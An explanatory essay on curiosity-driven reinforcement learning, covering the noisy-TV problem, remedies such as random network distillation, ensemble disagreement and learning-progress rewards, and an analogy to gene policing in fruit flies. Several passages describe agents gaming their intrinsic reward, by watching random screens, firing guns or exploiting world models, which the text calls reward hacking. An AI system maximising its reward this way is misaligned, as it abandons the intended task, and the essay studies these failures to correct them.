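Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a Doom maze, where the agent had to find a vest about 270 steps away. They replaced 40% of every image with white noise. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still got a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels struggled, although it had learned the same task without the noise.

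This experiment shows that the features can filter out noise that is always in view, but it does not test a television that the agent can choose to watch. Constant noise adds about the same expected error at every step, wherever the agent goes, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one room over another. It can still hurt a pixel-based agent by masking useful differences in reward. It can also make finding the vest less attractive, because success ends the episode and the agent stops collecting reward.

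### What agents learned from curiosity alone

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues ran curious agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received no game reward. The researchers also didn't tell them when an episode had ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive.

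The study compared four ways of representing the image for the forward model: raw pixels, inverse-dynamics features, features from a network trained to compress images, and random features from a network whose weights stay at their random starting values. Raw pixels worked badly in every environment. The compression features did fairly well but were somewhat unstable, so most of the later experiments used inverse-dynamics features and random features.

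Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and those with random features did so in 70%. For most of the training period, the shares were about 71% and 67%. Random play is easy to beat, but the agents' only information about the score was what appeared on the screen.

The design of the games partly explains these results. In Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict as more bricks are hit. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so curiosity alone discourages dying. In Super Mario Bros., reaching new scenery is both the aim of the game and a source of prediction error. The agent discovered 11 levels with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel.

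Pursuing curiosity did not always serve the goal of the game. In Pong, an agent controlling both paddles learned to keep the ball in play for so long that the rallies eventually broke the emulator. OpenAI reports that an agent facing the game's built-in opponent also tried to prolong the game rather than win. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random play.

In the game Bowling, the curious agent scored higher than agents trained directly on a clipped version of the game's reward. OpenAI's explanation is that the scoreboard flashes in a hard-to-predict way after a strike, which attracts the agent. The agent may have bowled strikes to see the flashing, much as another agent might watch a television, but it had to play well to see it.

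Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity suits Atari games because their designers arranged new sights and challenges to guide human players. Office buildings and warehouses aren't designed that way, so the Atari results are weaker evidence of how well curiosity would work for robots there.

### A television in the maze

The researchers did not notice the noisy-TV problem in the games, so they built an environment to test it. They began with a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. An agent trained on that reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. With curiosity added, agents typically learned to reach it every time, whether they used inverse-dynamics or random features.

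Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They report that the television "drastically slows down learning" with both kinds of features, and they show the effect as learning curves rather than a single number. Given enough time, the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a similar effect in small grid worlds with four or six rooms. Without a television, an agent rewarded for plain prediction error visited more states than one with no intrinsic reward. When they added a television that the agent could control, the agent no longer explored much of the environment.

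Random features fail because a fixed random network is never trained to ignore the television, so some of the picture passes into the features.

Inverse-dynamics features were meant to filter out such noise, but this fails when one of the agent's actions changes the channel. To infer that the agent took this action, the inverse model has to detect that the channel changed, which requires features that represent what was on the screen before and after.

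Suppose the television has ten channels, and pressing the button switches to one of the other nine at random. The features include ten numbers, with a 1 for the current channel and a 0 for each of the rest. When the agent leaves the button alone, the channel stays the same and the forward model can predict it exactly. When the agent presses the button, the best prediction is 1/9 for each of the other nine channels. The squared error is then

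(8/9)² + 8 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.89

at every press, however long the forward model trains. The encoder could represent the channels with smaller numbers and so reduce the error, but it can't remove the differences between them without making the button press harder to recognise.

If the television changes channels by itself, its picture contains no information about the agent's action, and the encoder can leave it out. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) calls this state noise and distinguishes it from action-triggered noise, which the agent's own actions set off. Pathak and colleagues' white noise was state noise, while the television in the maze produced action-triggered noise.

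The filter thus selects for what the agent can influence, but curiosity works only when the agent can learn to predict the outcomes. The button lets the agent control when the picture changes but not what appears next. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the resulting behaviour as reward hacking, because the agent maximises its intrinsic reward by watching television without gaining useful information.

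### Getting stuck without a television

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) reported similar behaviour without an added television, using the standard actions of DMLab, a three-dimensional research environment. One of these actions fires a gun. In mazes where reward was very rare, an agent using inverse-dynamics curiosity learned to keep firing until it ran out of ammunition. Each shot changed the image in a way that was hard to predict.

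The researchers compared the standard algorithm PPO with and without this form of curiosity, averaging results over 30 runs. Each episode used a randomly generated maze with a new layout and new textures.

| Test | PPO alone | PPO with curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward, ordinary mazes | 27.0 | 23.8 |
| Task reward, goal never near the start | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Task reward, mazes with doors | 1.5 | 2.7 |
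| Area covered, no task reward | 191 | 72 |
| Area covered, no task reward and no firing | 217 | 87 |

Curiosity helped a little in the two tasks where the goal was hardest to find. Without any task reward, the curious agent covered less than half the area that PPO alone did, even though PPO alone had nothing to learn from. The curious agent's coverage rose briefly early in training and then declined. In Pathak and colleagues' Doom maze, by contrast, curious agents visited many more rooms than random ones. That maze was fixed, so a predictor can gradually learn it.

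Removing the gun barely improved the comparison, so firing was not the main cause. Based on videos, Savinov and colleagues suspect that the agent stayed close to walls with varied textures because small movements there change the view most. Unlike the random pictures on a noisy TV, the textures are fixed within an episode. But a turn can reveal a patch of wall that was outside the previous image, and in a newly generated maze the predictor has no information about what is on it. Training on more mazes would not remove the resulting error.

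## Remedies for the noisy-TV problem

For the robot to stop watching the random screen, its reward must fade there but not in a new corridor. Researchers have tried rewarding the predictor's improvement, the novelty of an image, the disagreement among several predictors, and the prediction error that remains after accounting for noise.

### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber proposed an answer in 1991, which was to reward the policy for the predictor's improvement instead of its error. In the simplest version,

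reward = error before an update − error after it.

In the earlier example, the squared error in the corridor starts at 1 and halves with each visit, while at the screen it stays at 0.25.

| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the corridor | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| Reward at the screen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The corridor's rewards add up to 1, the total removable error. The robot still earns nothing for crossing familiar floor, but it no longer gives up any reward by leaving the screen to do so.

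Much depends on how the program measures improvement. The easiest way is to test the predictor on the same transition just before and just after training on it. Suppose the predictor expects 0.5, the screen shows 1, and training moves the prediction a tenth of the way, to 0.55. The squared error on that digit falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, so the robot earns 0.05. If the screen then shows 0, the prediction moves back down and the robot earns about 0.06. The robot keeps earning these rewards indefinitely even though the predictor gets no better at guessing the next digit, and from the fifth visit they exceed the reward in the corridor.

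Learning Progress Monitoring, the method that Hou and colleagues propose, avoids this by testing the predictor on an observation it has not trained on. A second network, g, estimates the logarithm of the error that the predictor made before its latest update. The reward is

g(s, a) − ln(error of the current predictor).

At the screen, both terms equal ln 0.25, so the reward is zero. In the corridor, an update that halves the error gives a reward of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whether the error falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.002 to 0.001. The logarithm could therefore lead the robot to keep refining predictions that are already good.

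Burda and colleagues had earlier thought that rewards based on measures of improvement took too much computation to use at scale, but Hou and colleagues' method needs only one extra network.

### Information gain

The theory behind these rewards uses information gain, which measures how much an observation changes an agent's beliefs about how its environment works. Schmidhuber describes a 1995 system whose predictor estimated the probability of each outcome. The system's reward was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimates before and after each new experience. If the screen has shown 500 ones in 1,000 digits, another 1 moves the estimated probability of a 1 from 0.5 to about 0.5005, and the gain is about 0.0000005.

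Before an action, the expected information gain is

entropy of the next state − its average entropy once the environment's rules are known.

The subtraction removes the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. Once the robot knows the odds at the screen, both terms are 0.69, so their difference is zero. An exact calculation requires a probability for every set of rules the environment might follow. This is rarely feasible with images, so practical methods use substitutes.

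Hou and colleagues call their reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but they prove only that, under their assumptions, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. A larger reward could still accompany a smaller gain.

The way an agent scores a change in its beliefs also matters, even when it calculates those beliefs exactly. Viteri and colleagues compare several such scores, including one that adds up the absolute changes in probability. Suppose the agent starts with 16 equally likely worlds. Learning at once which one is real changes one probability from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen to 0, for a reward of 1.875. Two yes-or-no questions that each halve the number of possible worlds earn 2 in total, but leave four worlds possible. An agent maximizing this score could therefore choose the two questions over the complete answer.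 Measuring the information gained in bits avoids this, because the complete answer is worth 4 bits and the two questions only 2. Viteri and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible worlds is finite and each has a nonzero prior probability, a strictly more informative policy always scores higher on total undiscounted information.

### Unfamiliar images

Random network distillation, or RND, gives the predictor a different question. Burda and colleagues take a network f with random weights that never change, which turns each image into a list of numbers. Another network, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers on the images the agent has seen. The reward for reaching the state s′ is

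‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².

Because f always gives the same output for the same image, predicting that output involves no randomness. The designer can also give f̂ enough capacity to copy f. At the screen, f̂ soon learns f's outputs for the images of 0 and 1. Nobody can predict which image comes next, but the reward doesn't depend on predicting it.

Burda and colleagues used handwritten digits to test whether f̂ would learn to copy f on every possible image, which would leave no reward for new rooms. They trained f̂ mostly on zeros and found that its error on another digit fell only as they added examples of that digit, so ordinary training did not generalise too far.

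RND made progress on Montezuma's Revenge, where most agents had found few rewards. Without any game reward, it consistently found more than half of the rooms. With the game reward added, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Agents also explored more rooms when they were trained with an intrinsic return that continued past "game over". If the return ended there, a failed jump would cut off all future novelty, which would discourage the agent from attempting dangerous jumps towards new rooms.

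RND rewards new images but not new knowledge of what actions do. If a robot discovers that pressing a button takes it from one familiar room to another, RND gives it no reward for the discovery.

RND also struggles with a television that rarely repeats an image. A 42 × 42 screen of black and white pixels has 2¹⁷⁶⁴ possible images, so the robot will almost never see one twice, and the predictor f̂ can reduce its error only by generalising across them. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders an extra action that replaced the next frame with photographs from a large collection. RND beat curiosity based on raw pixels when this action was unavailable, but adding the action left it vulnerable. They suggest that RND can still trap an agent when the number of new images is large.

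### Disagreement as a reward

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five predictors on different random resamples of the agent's data and rewarded the variance of their predictions:

average over k of ‖Mₖ(s, a) − M̄(s, a)‖²,

where M̄ is the mean of the five predictions. If each predictor averages the digits in its own resample of the n digits seen so far, this variance is about 0.25/n. After 100 looks at the screen, the reward has fallen to about 0.0025, while the raw error is still about 0.25.

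In a 3D maze like the one in the 2018 television experiment, the two rewards worked about equally well without a television, and disagreement did better when the agent had one it could control. Disagreement also did better in Atari games with sticky actions. Rewarding the variance of the predictors' errors, rather than the variance of their predictions, worked much worse, because five predictors can make quite different predictions and still be equally wrong.

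Disagreement doesn't depend on what actually happens next, so the program can differentiate it directly and adjust the policy without trial and error. On a real robot arm, Pathak and colleagues used this to train a policy that touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for error-based curiosity. Both the reward and the training method differed in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much disagreement itself contributed.

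*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) trained the exploring policy entirely inside a learned world model. Error-based curiosity computes its reward after an agent has seen the outcome, when the place is less new. The paper's agent, Plan2Explore, instead looks for imagined states where five small predictors disagree, goes there in the real environment, and trains the world model on what it finds.

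The reward is derived from information gain, which is the total entropy of the prediction minus the entropy due to noise. Each of the five predictors assumes the same fixed amount of noise, so the subtracted entropy is constant and the policy can maximise the gain by maximising the total entropy. That entropy grows as the five predictions move apart, so their variance is a convenient stand-in for it. The reward covers only what the agent can learn about the average outcome, so the agent earns nothing for learning that one place is noisier than another.

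Plan2Explore controlled simulated bodies from camera images and explored without task rewards. The researchers then supplied a reward function and trained a new policy inside the finished world model. Across 20 tasks, this policy performed nearly as well as an agent that had received the task's reward throughout. The tasks tested how well disagreement guides exploration, but none had a noisy television, so they did not test how well it resists noise.

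Ensembles need more computing resources than a single predictor. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes one set-up in which the ensemble had 26.47 million parameters and a single predictor had 2.65 million.

### Why offline learning subtracts the same quantity

In offline learning, methods subtract disagreement between models from the predicted reward because the agent can't collect new data to correct the models' mistakes. A curiosity-driven agent can collect that data, so it receives disagreement as a reward.

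Suppose that, in the building with ninety familiar corridors worth 1 each and ten poorly known rooms, nine of the rooms are dead ends worth 0 and one contains a shortcut worth 3. An online robot that tries every room once earns 3 points over ten trips, when the corridors would have earned it 10. But it has now found the shortcut, which earns 2 points more per trip than a corridor, so after four more trips the robot is ahead.

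An offline planner must choose before it can try any of the rooms. If a bonus for disagreement makes it pick one of the ten at random, it earns 0.3 on average instead of 1, and it cannot use the result to choose better. Its highest estimates also tend to be inflated, and subtracting disagreement helps correct them.

In the online calculation, a mistake only wastes a trip. If a mistake could destroy the robot, online exploration needs a safety limit as well as a bonus.

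Using uncertainty as a bonus instead of a penalty doesn't remove the problem of shared errors. If all five models wrongly predict that a room is a dead end, the curious robot has no reason to look inside. However, the choice of uncertainty measure matters more online. MOPO's measure includes randomness in the environment. As a penalty, it only makes a policy too cautious near the draughty window, but as a bonus it would keep the robot there.

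### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a single network to predict both the next image and how noisy each pixel will be. For each pixel, their aleatoric mapping agent (AMA) receives

(s′ − μ̂)² − ησ̂²,

averaged over the image, where μ̂ is the predicted value, σ̂² the predicted variance and η a weight. Training minimises the average of

½(s′ − μ̂)²/σ̂² + (λ/2) ln σ̂².

The network can lower the first term by predicting a higher variance σ̂² for a noisy pixel, but doing so raises the second term. With λ = 1, the loss is smallest when σ̂² equals the average squared error. At the screen, that error is 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward averages 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

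A television hardly affected AMA's exploration in the grid worlds where it had stopped plain curiosity. AMA also did much better than raw-pixel error in the two video games with photographs.

The settings in these tests subtracted more than the noise from the reward. In the grid worlds λ was 0.1, so the loss was smallest when σ̂² was ten times the squared error. The program replaced the resulting negative rewards with zero. In the video games λ was 1 and η was 2, so the screen would earn −0.25 and the agent would avoid it. This helps against televisions but can also make the agent avoid useful places. For example, a corridor with 0.1 of learnable error and 0.2 of noise would earn 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.1.

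The network can also treat errors as noise when they come from a lack of training. If its errors in a new corridor average 1, it may learn to predict a variance of 1 before it learns what the corridor looks like, and the robot then gets no curiosity reward for staying. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to separate the two kinds of error cleanly, and that the variance estimates may be unreliable far from the training data, where a curious agent is meant to explore.

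A noisy place can also lead somewhere worth exploring. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) uses a reward for epistemic novelty minus a penalty for noise, but reduces the penalty where the agent could soon find something new. Under this rule, a robot could cross a flickering doorway to reach an unexplored room.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

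*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward based on how well an agent can account for an outcome after it has happened. The paper uses the example of someone who bets that a die will show six and loses. They couldn't have predicted the result, but they can work out afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five. Given that and the rules of the game, the loss is exactly what they should expect.

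One network looks at the state, the action and the actual next state, and produces a summary z of whatever was random. A second network, F, tries to reconstruct the next state from s, a and z. The reward is

(1/λ) × ‖s′ − F(s, a, z)‖² + (a measure of how much z depends on s and a).

λ sets the balance between the two terms. At the screen, z can be the digit. F then reconstructs the image perfectly, and the digit doesn't depend on anything the robot did, so both terms reach zero.

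Without the second term, z could copy the next state everywhere and all curiosity would vanish. In a new corridor, what the robot sees depends on where it was and how it moved, so copying the view into z would raise the second term. The reward falls to zero only when F has learned the predictable part of the view from s and a.

Jarrett and colleagues prove that, for a small enough λ, the reward is never smaller than the divergence between the true environment and the learned model, and that it vanishes when the networks are optimal. But the program can only estimate the second term. It does this by training another network to tell matching combinations of s, a and z from mismatched ones, and on average the estimate is no higher than the true value. The reward used in practice can therefore fall below the guaranteed minimum.

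They added the method to BYOL-Explore, an agent that seeks prediction errors in learned features, and tested it in a maze with four moving blocks. Without noise, every agent they compared explored the whole maze. When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got beyond the first two, while RND and the hindsight version got past all four. They then made the "do nothing" action fill the view with random pixels. BYOL-Explore chose that action endlessly and RND also did badly, but the hindsight version explored as well as it had without noise.

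In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no game reward, BYOL-Explore stopped making progress almost immediately, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the hindsight version matched BYOL-Explore's performance.

### A grid that is half noise

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from the predictor's total improvement on everything it has seen. If the program adds up the improvements on one transition over the rest of training, the intermediate errors cancel, leaving

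error now − error at the end of training.

The final error is unknown during training, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The critic learns to predict the predictor's error on each transition just after an update. The reward is the current error minus the critic's estimate. In the corridor, the reward starts at 1 and shrinks to 0, and at the screen it is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, provided the critic's estimate is correct.

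The test used a 30 × 30 grid in which every cell showed a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half, each cell always showed the same pattern, while in the other half, every visit produced a new random one. The best guess for a random pattern is 0.5 for every pixel, which gives an error of √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07. After the agents had moved for 35,000 steps, the researchers measured the predictor's error on the half with fixed patterns. The figures are means and standard deviations over five runs.

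| What the agent seeks | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 ± 0.38 |
| Raw error | 7.11 ± 0.15 |
| One-step improvement on the same transition | 2.94 ± 0.40 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 ± 0.79 |
| RND, given the cell's position | 2.22 ± 0.11 |
| RND, given the pixels | 6.84 ± 0.21 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 ± 0.08 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 ± 0.06 |

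The agent that sought raw error ended at 7.11, no better than guessing 0.5 for every pixel of a pattern it could have learned. The two RND agents differed only in their input, and the one that received the pixels failed because the noisy half kept producing new images. This result isolates the weakness that Mavor-Parker and colleagues suspected.

One-step improvement did worse than random moves on average. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the randomness of measuring improvement from a single observation. Testing the predictor on the pattern it has just trained on may also have rewarded the agent for visiting noise, as in the screen example.

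The critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps, long before the predictor had learned the fixed patterns. The agent spent about 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 95% for the version that was given the true noise level.

Several features of the test made this easier. The critic received the cell's position, and the noise was equally strong across one half of the grid, so the critic had a simple boundary to learn. Random movement was also a strong baseline because the grid had no interior walls. Bhaskara and Wang compared only rewards that need a single predictor, which excluded ensembles, so the test doesn't show whether the critic beats ensemble disagreement.

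The critic also corrects underestimates of noise more readily than overestimates. If it underestimates the noise in a cell, the reward stays high, so the agent returns and collects more data to correct the estimate. If it overestimates the noise in a learnable cell, the agent has less incentive to return and collect that data.

### Curiosity from a frozen sequence model

Another way to measure learning progress is to use an in-context learner, a sequence model that, like a large language model, adapts its predictions to the examples in its input without changing its weights. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) trained such models on many randomly generated environments, froze them, and used their predictions to reward an exploring policy.

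Their reward for an observation is the sum, over all later observations, of

ln(probability given the full history) − ln(probability with that observation masked).

One remedy is to reward the agent for an observation if it helps the model predict what comes later. Once the model has learned the odds, a random digit on the TV screen doesn't help, so the agent gets no reward for watching it.

This fails when a random outcome persists. Suppose the robot presses the button on the ten-channel television and then leaves it alone for a step. The model predicts the next picture with certainty when its history includes the new channel, but gives each of the nine possible channels a probability of 1/9 when that channel is masked. The robot receives a reward of ln 9 ≈ 2.2, although it has learned nothing about how the television works. It can repeat this forever by pressing the button every other step.

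Elmoznino and colleagues prove that for any reward computed from finitely many of the model's predictions, there is some environment in which the reward does not equal the expected information gain. The result covers environments where outcomes are partly random and one state influences the next, as is true for most robots.

Their positive result applies to experiments in which each outcome depends only on the chosen action and some fixed unknown facts. In these experiments, the expected reward approaches the information gain as the number of later observations grows. A second reward, based on how much better the model would predict an outcome after learning from it, overestimates the information gain but also converges to it.

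Both new rewards did better than random choices on three noisy problems, while a policy that sought surprising outcomes did worse. In the first problem, the policy chose where to measure an unknown function, with some areas noisier than others. In the second, Mastermind, it guessed a secret colour code, and the game replaced one colour at random before giving feedback. In the third, Alchemy, it worked out how potions transform stones, and one type of stone gave random results. Without noise, seeking surprise worked well in Mastermind and Alchemy.

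The frozen model learned from randomly chosen actions, so, like a world model, it may be less accurate on the histories that the trained policy produces. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest training the model and the policy together, but the reward would then keep changing, which could make learning unstable.

### From small environments to larger ones

Small environments are good for exposing failures. When an agent in a simple grid spends its time on noise, researchers know exactly what was learnable and can rule out most other explanations. Success there is weaker evidence that a method will work in more complex environments, because the method may depend on the noise being easy to recognise. Bhaskara and Wang say they have not yet tested their method in high-dimensional environments.

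Results can also differ between small environments. Hou and colleagues tested several remedies on a simulated car in a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The figures, from five runs, show the percentage of possible positions and speeds that the car visited.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
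| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
| RND | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 |
| AMA (error minus noise) | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 |
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |

Noise reduced coverage least for learning progress. However, its lead over disagreement in the noisy version was small relative to the spread, and disagreement covered more without noise. AMA had worked well with noisy TVs in its original tests, but here it did about as badly as the inverse-dynamics features it was meant to improve on.

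The video games are a more demanding test because they have large images and long tasks. Hou and colleagues report the best score in four of six Atari tests. Three of the six included an action that showed random photographs. In Space Invaders, adding the photographs lowered their agent's score by only 3.9%, while the method that scored best without photographs scored nothing with them. Jarrett and colleagues' results with sticky actions also suggest that hindsight helps, but they used three runs for Montezuma's Revenge and only one per game in their broader comparison of ten games.

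Scores are also an unreliable measure of exploration. In the game Bank Heist, the banks move to random places whenever the player's car leaves one maze and enters the next. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an ordinary curious agent kept driving in and out of mazes. It scored well because new banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, but it covered less and less of the maze. Adding AMA increased coverage and lowered the score. Jarrett and colleagues measured exploration by score in the same game, and reported that the hindsight agent scored far higher than BYOL-Explore. Without a measure of coverage, that result doesn't show which agent explored more.

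## Are these restraints a form of policing?

Uncertainty penalties, ensembles and learning-progress rewards all reduce what a policy can gain from a predictor's errors, much as workers in an insect colony reduce what other workers gain by laying eggs when they eat those eggs. Brandvain and Wade trace the term "policing" to Francis Ratnieks, who applied it to such colonies (*The evolution of competition and policing*, 2007).

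Brandvain and Wade build on a model by Steven Frank that shows how policing removes a gain. Let z be how hard one member of a group competes, z̄ the group's average, a the level of policing and c its cost. If all members police equally, a member's fitness is

(a − ca + (1 − a)z/z̄) × (1 − (1 − a)z̄).

The first factor is the member's share of the group's resources, and the second is the group's productivity, which falls as competition rises. Policing divides a fraction a of the resources evenly and leaves the rest to competition. Suppose the average level of competition is 0.4 and one member competes at 0.6. Without policing, that member's fitness is 0.90 and an average member's is 0.60. With a = 0.8 and c = 0.1, their fitnesses are 0.94 and 0.85. Policing therefore cuts the aggressive member's advantage by more than two-thirds and raises the group's average fitness.

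Policing lowers the fitness of the individuals that do it, so selection within a group works against it, while selection between groups favours it. But a policy and a predictor belong to one agent, so conflict between genes in one organism is a closer comparison than conflict between animals.

### A selfish gene and its suppressor

In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, as in humans, males have an X and a Y chromosome. Normally half of a male's sperm carry the X and produce daughters, and the rest carry the Y and produce sons. A gene on his X chromosome therefore reaches about half of his offspring. The gene *Dox* (short for "Distorter on the X") raises that share by disrupting the development of sperm that carry the Y. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of an affected male's offspring are daughters.

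Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, give two reasons why genes of this kind harm the rest of the genome. A male carrying one has fewer working sperm, and he produces too many offspring of the more common sex. Every fly has one father and one mother, so in a population with four females for every male, a son leaves on average four times as many offspring as a daughter, and most of the male's other genes would spread better through sons.

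A gene on another chromosome, *Nmy* ("Not much yang"), normally silences *Dox*. The RNA made from *Nmy* folds into a hairpin, which the cell cuts into pieces about 21 letters long. These pieces match the RNA of *Dox* and direct the cell's machinery to silence it. They match because *Nmy* arose from a copy of *Dox*, as Tao, Araripe and colleagues (2007) found in *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II*.

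Vedanayagam, Herbette and colleagues (2023), in *Essential and recurrent roles for hairpin RNAs*, deleted *Nmy*. At 18°C, about 90% of the offspring of males without it were daughters. About half of the developing sperm nuclei failed to take their normal needle shape, and the misshapen ones carried the Y. Tao and colleagues had found that males with no working copy of *Nmy* or *Dox* had a normal sex ratio among their offspring, so the fly needs *Nmy* to keep the ratio normal only because of *Dox*.

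The conflict has continued beyond this one pair. Presgraves and colleagues count five *Dox*-like genes on the X chromosome of *D. simulans* and twelve in each of two closely related species, but none in more distant relatives. Each of the three species also has two hairpin genes, which seem to silence different subsets of the *Dox* family.

*The Meaning of Intragenomic Conflict* (Gardner and Ubeda, 2017) defines a conflict as a case where the same change in an organism raises one gene's inclusive fitness and lowers another's. Inclusive fitness measures how well a gene passes on copies of itself through its carrier and the carrier's relatives. Genes have no intentions, but those that leave more copies become more common, so the genes in natural populations look as though they were trying to leave more copies.

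### Why most of the genome usually prevails

The biologist Egbert Leigh proposed that a "parliament of genes" suppresses selfish elements, because these elements harm most other genes, and that majority has many more chances to produce a suppressor. Scott and West tested this idea with a model.

- The population is large and mates at random, and each individual has two copies of every gene.
- A selfish gene shifts some trait by an amount k from the value that is best for the individual. An individual with one copy passes it to (1 + t)/2 of its offspring instead of half, but has a fraction c_trait fewer offspring. Both t and c_trait rise with k.
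- A suppressor elsewhere in the genome can block the selfish gene completely. It acts only when the selfish gene is present, and costs its carrier a fraction c_sup of its offspring, whatever the value of k.

The selfish gene spreads if t(1 − c_trait) is greater than c_trait. Once every individual has it, those without the suppressor leave 1 − c_trait offspring, compared with 1 − c_sup for those with it. While the suppressor is rare, each generation therefore multiplies its frequency by

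(1 − c_sup)/(1 − c_trait).

A suppressor gene spreads if suppression reduces fitness less than the harm it prevents. Suppose suppression reduces fitness by 1%. If the selfish gene reduces its carrier's fitness by 0.5%, the suppressor disappears. If the reduction is 5%, the suppressor doubles in frequency about every 17 generations, and at 20% it doubles in just over three. The more a selfish gene harms the individual, the faster its suppressor spreads, while selfish genes that do little harm can persist.

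Selection also tends to strengthen a selfish gene, because variants with a larger k can be transmitted more often, up to the point where the extra harm outweighs the gain. This often pushes the gene past the threshold at which a suppressor can spread. The suppressor then removes the gene's advantage, and the gene disappears.

New selfish genes keep arising, so Scott and West also calculated the average distortion over time. Let θ be the fraction of the genome that would benefit from distorting the trait, which can't exceed one half. If selfish genes are harmful enough to provoke suppression, and they and their suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion is about

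kθ/(1 − θ).

Scott and West estimate that θ is about 0.04 in human females for genes that would benefit from a surplus of daughters. The average distortion would then be only about 4% of k. This formula assumes that selfish genes arise rarely enough for the population to deal with each one before the next appears.

In natural populations of *D. simulans*, suppression is stronger where sex-ratio distortion is stronger, as the model predicts. But Scott and West do not claim that the majority always wins. Their model covers only selfish genes that gain by distorting a trait, and it assumes that a suppressor can arise. Presgraves and colleagues describe an apparently ancient sex-ratio distorter in *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Extensive surveys have found no suppressor for it, and nobody knows why.

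### The comparison, part by part

The researchers who designed the restraints on policies justify them in terms of statistics and learning, so comparing them with policing is an interpretation.

| | *Dox* in the fruit fly | A policy in a world model | A curious policy at a noisy screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gains? | *Dox*, through extra daughters | The policy's predicted return | The policy's intrinsic reward |
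| What bears the cost? | Most of the male's other genes | The real task | Exploration of the rest of the building |
| What detects the offence? | Small RNAs that match *Dox* | Disagreement or predicted spread in an ensemble | A lack of improvement in the predictor |
| What removes the gain? | Silencing of *Dox* | A lower reward, or the need to succeed in several models | A reward that falls to zero |

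An uncertainty penalty resembles policing in Frank's model because it lowers the payoff without preventing the behaviour. The robot can still drive at the table, but if the penalty is large enough, doing so no longer improves its score.

The two kinds of agent differ in the second row of the table. A curious policy that moves towards noise raises both its own reward and the predictor's loss, which has the same form as Gardner and Ubeda's definition of conflict. A policy that exploits a world model doesn't raise the model's loss, because that loss covers only real transitions and the exploit happens in imagined ones. The exploit instead lowers the real return, which neither network's training measures until the agent collects new data.

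In the fly, the genes that are harmed can themselves produce a suppressor. In a model-based agent, performance on the real task suffers, but the task cannot produce a suppressor, so the designer has to supply one.

### Where the comparison fails

*Nmy* could spread because flies with it left more offspring than flies without it. Policies and world models do not reproduce or compete for places in the next generation. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their Doom policy with an evolution strategy, but the policy's variants competed with one another, not with the world model. So nothing in an ordinary agent strengthens a restraint when exploitation becomes more harmful. The penalty weight λ changes only if the designer changes it or writes a rule to change it.

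The designer also writes both objectives, and can remove the source of the conflict by replacing a reward for prediction error with a reward for improvement in prediction. Evolution has no equivalent way to stop *Dox* from benefiting from extra daughters. *Nmy* blocks only one way for the X chromosome to produce them, and the X chromosome would still benefit from others. Because the designer imposes the restraint from outside, no part of the agent has to give up anything to enforce it, so there is no need to explain why individuals would make sacrifices to police others. The restraint still has drawbacks, such as added computing time and the rejection of some good plans.

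The most important practical difference is that an uncertainty penalty tracks uncertainty rather than harm. In Scott and West's model, a suppressor spreads because of harm to the individual. In the building with a hundred plans, an uncertainty penalty falls as heavily on the hidden shortcut as on the dead ends. If all the models share an error, the harm may be large while the penalty is zero. Wang's simulated robot even seemed to collide more often under such a penalty. *Nmy* detects its target much more specifically, because its small RNAs match the sequence of the gene it suppresses.

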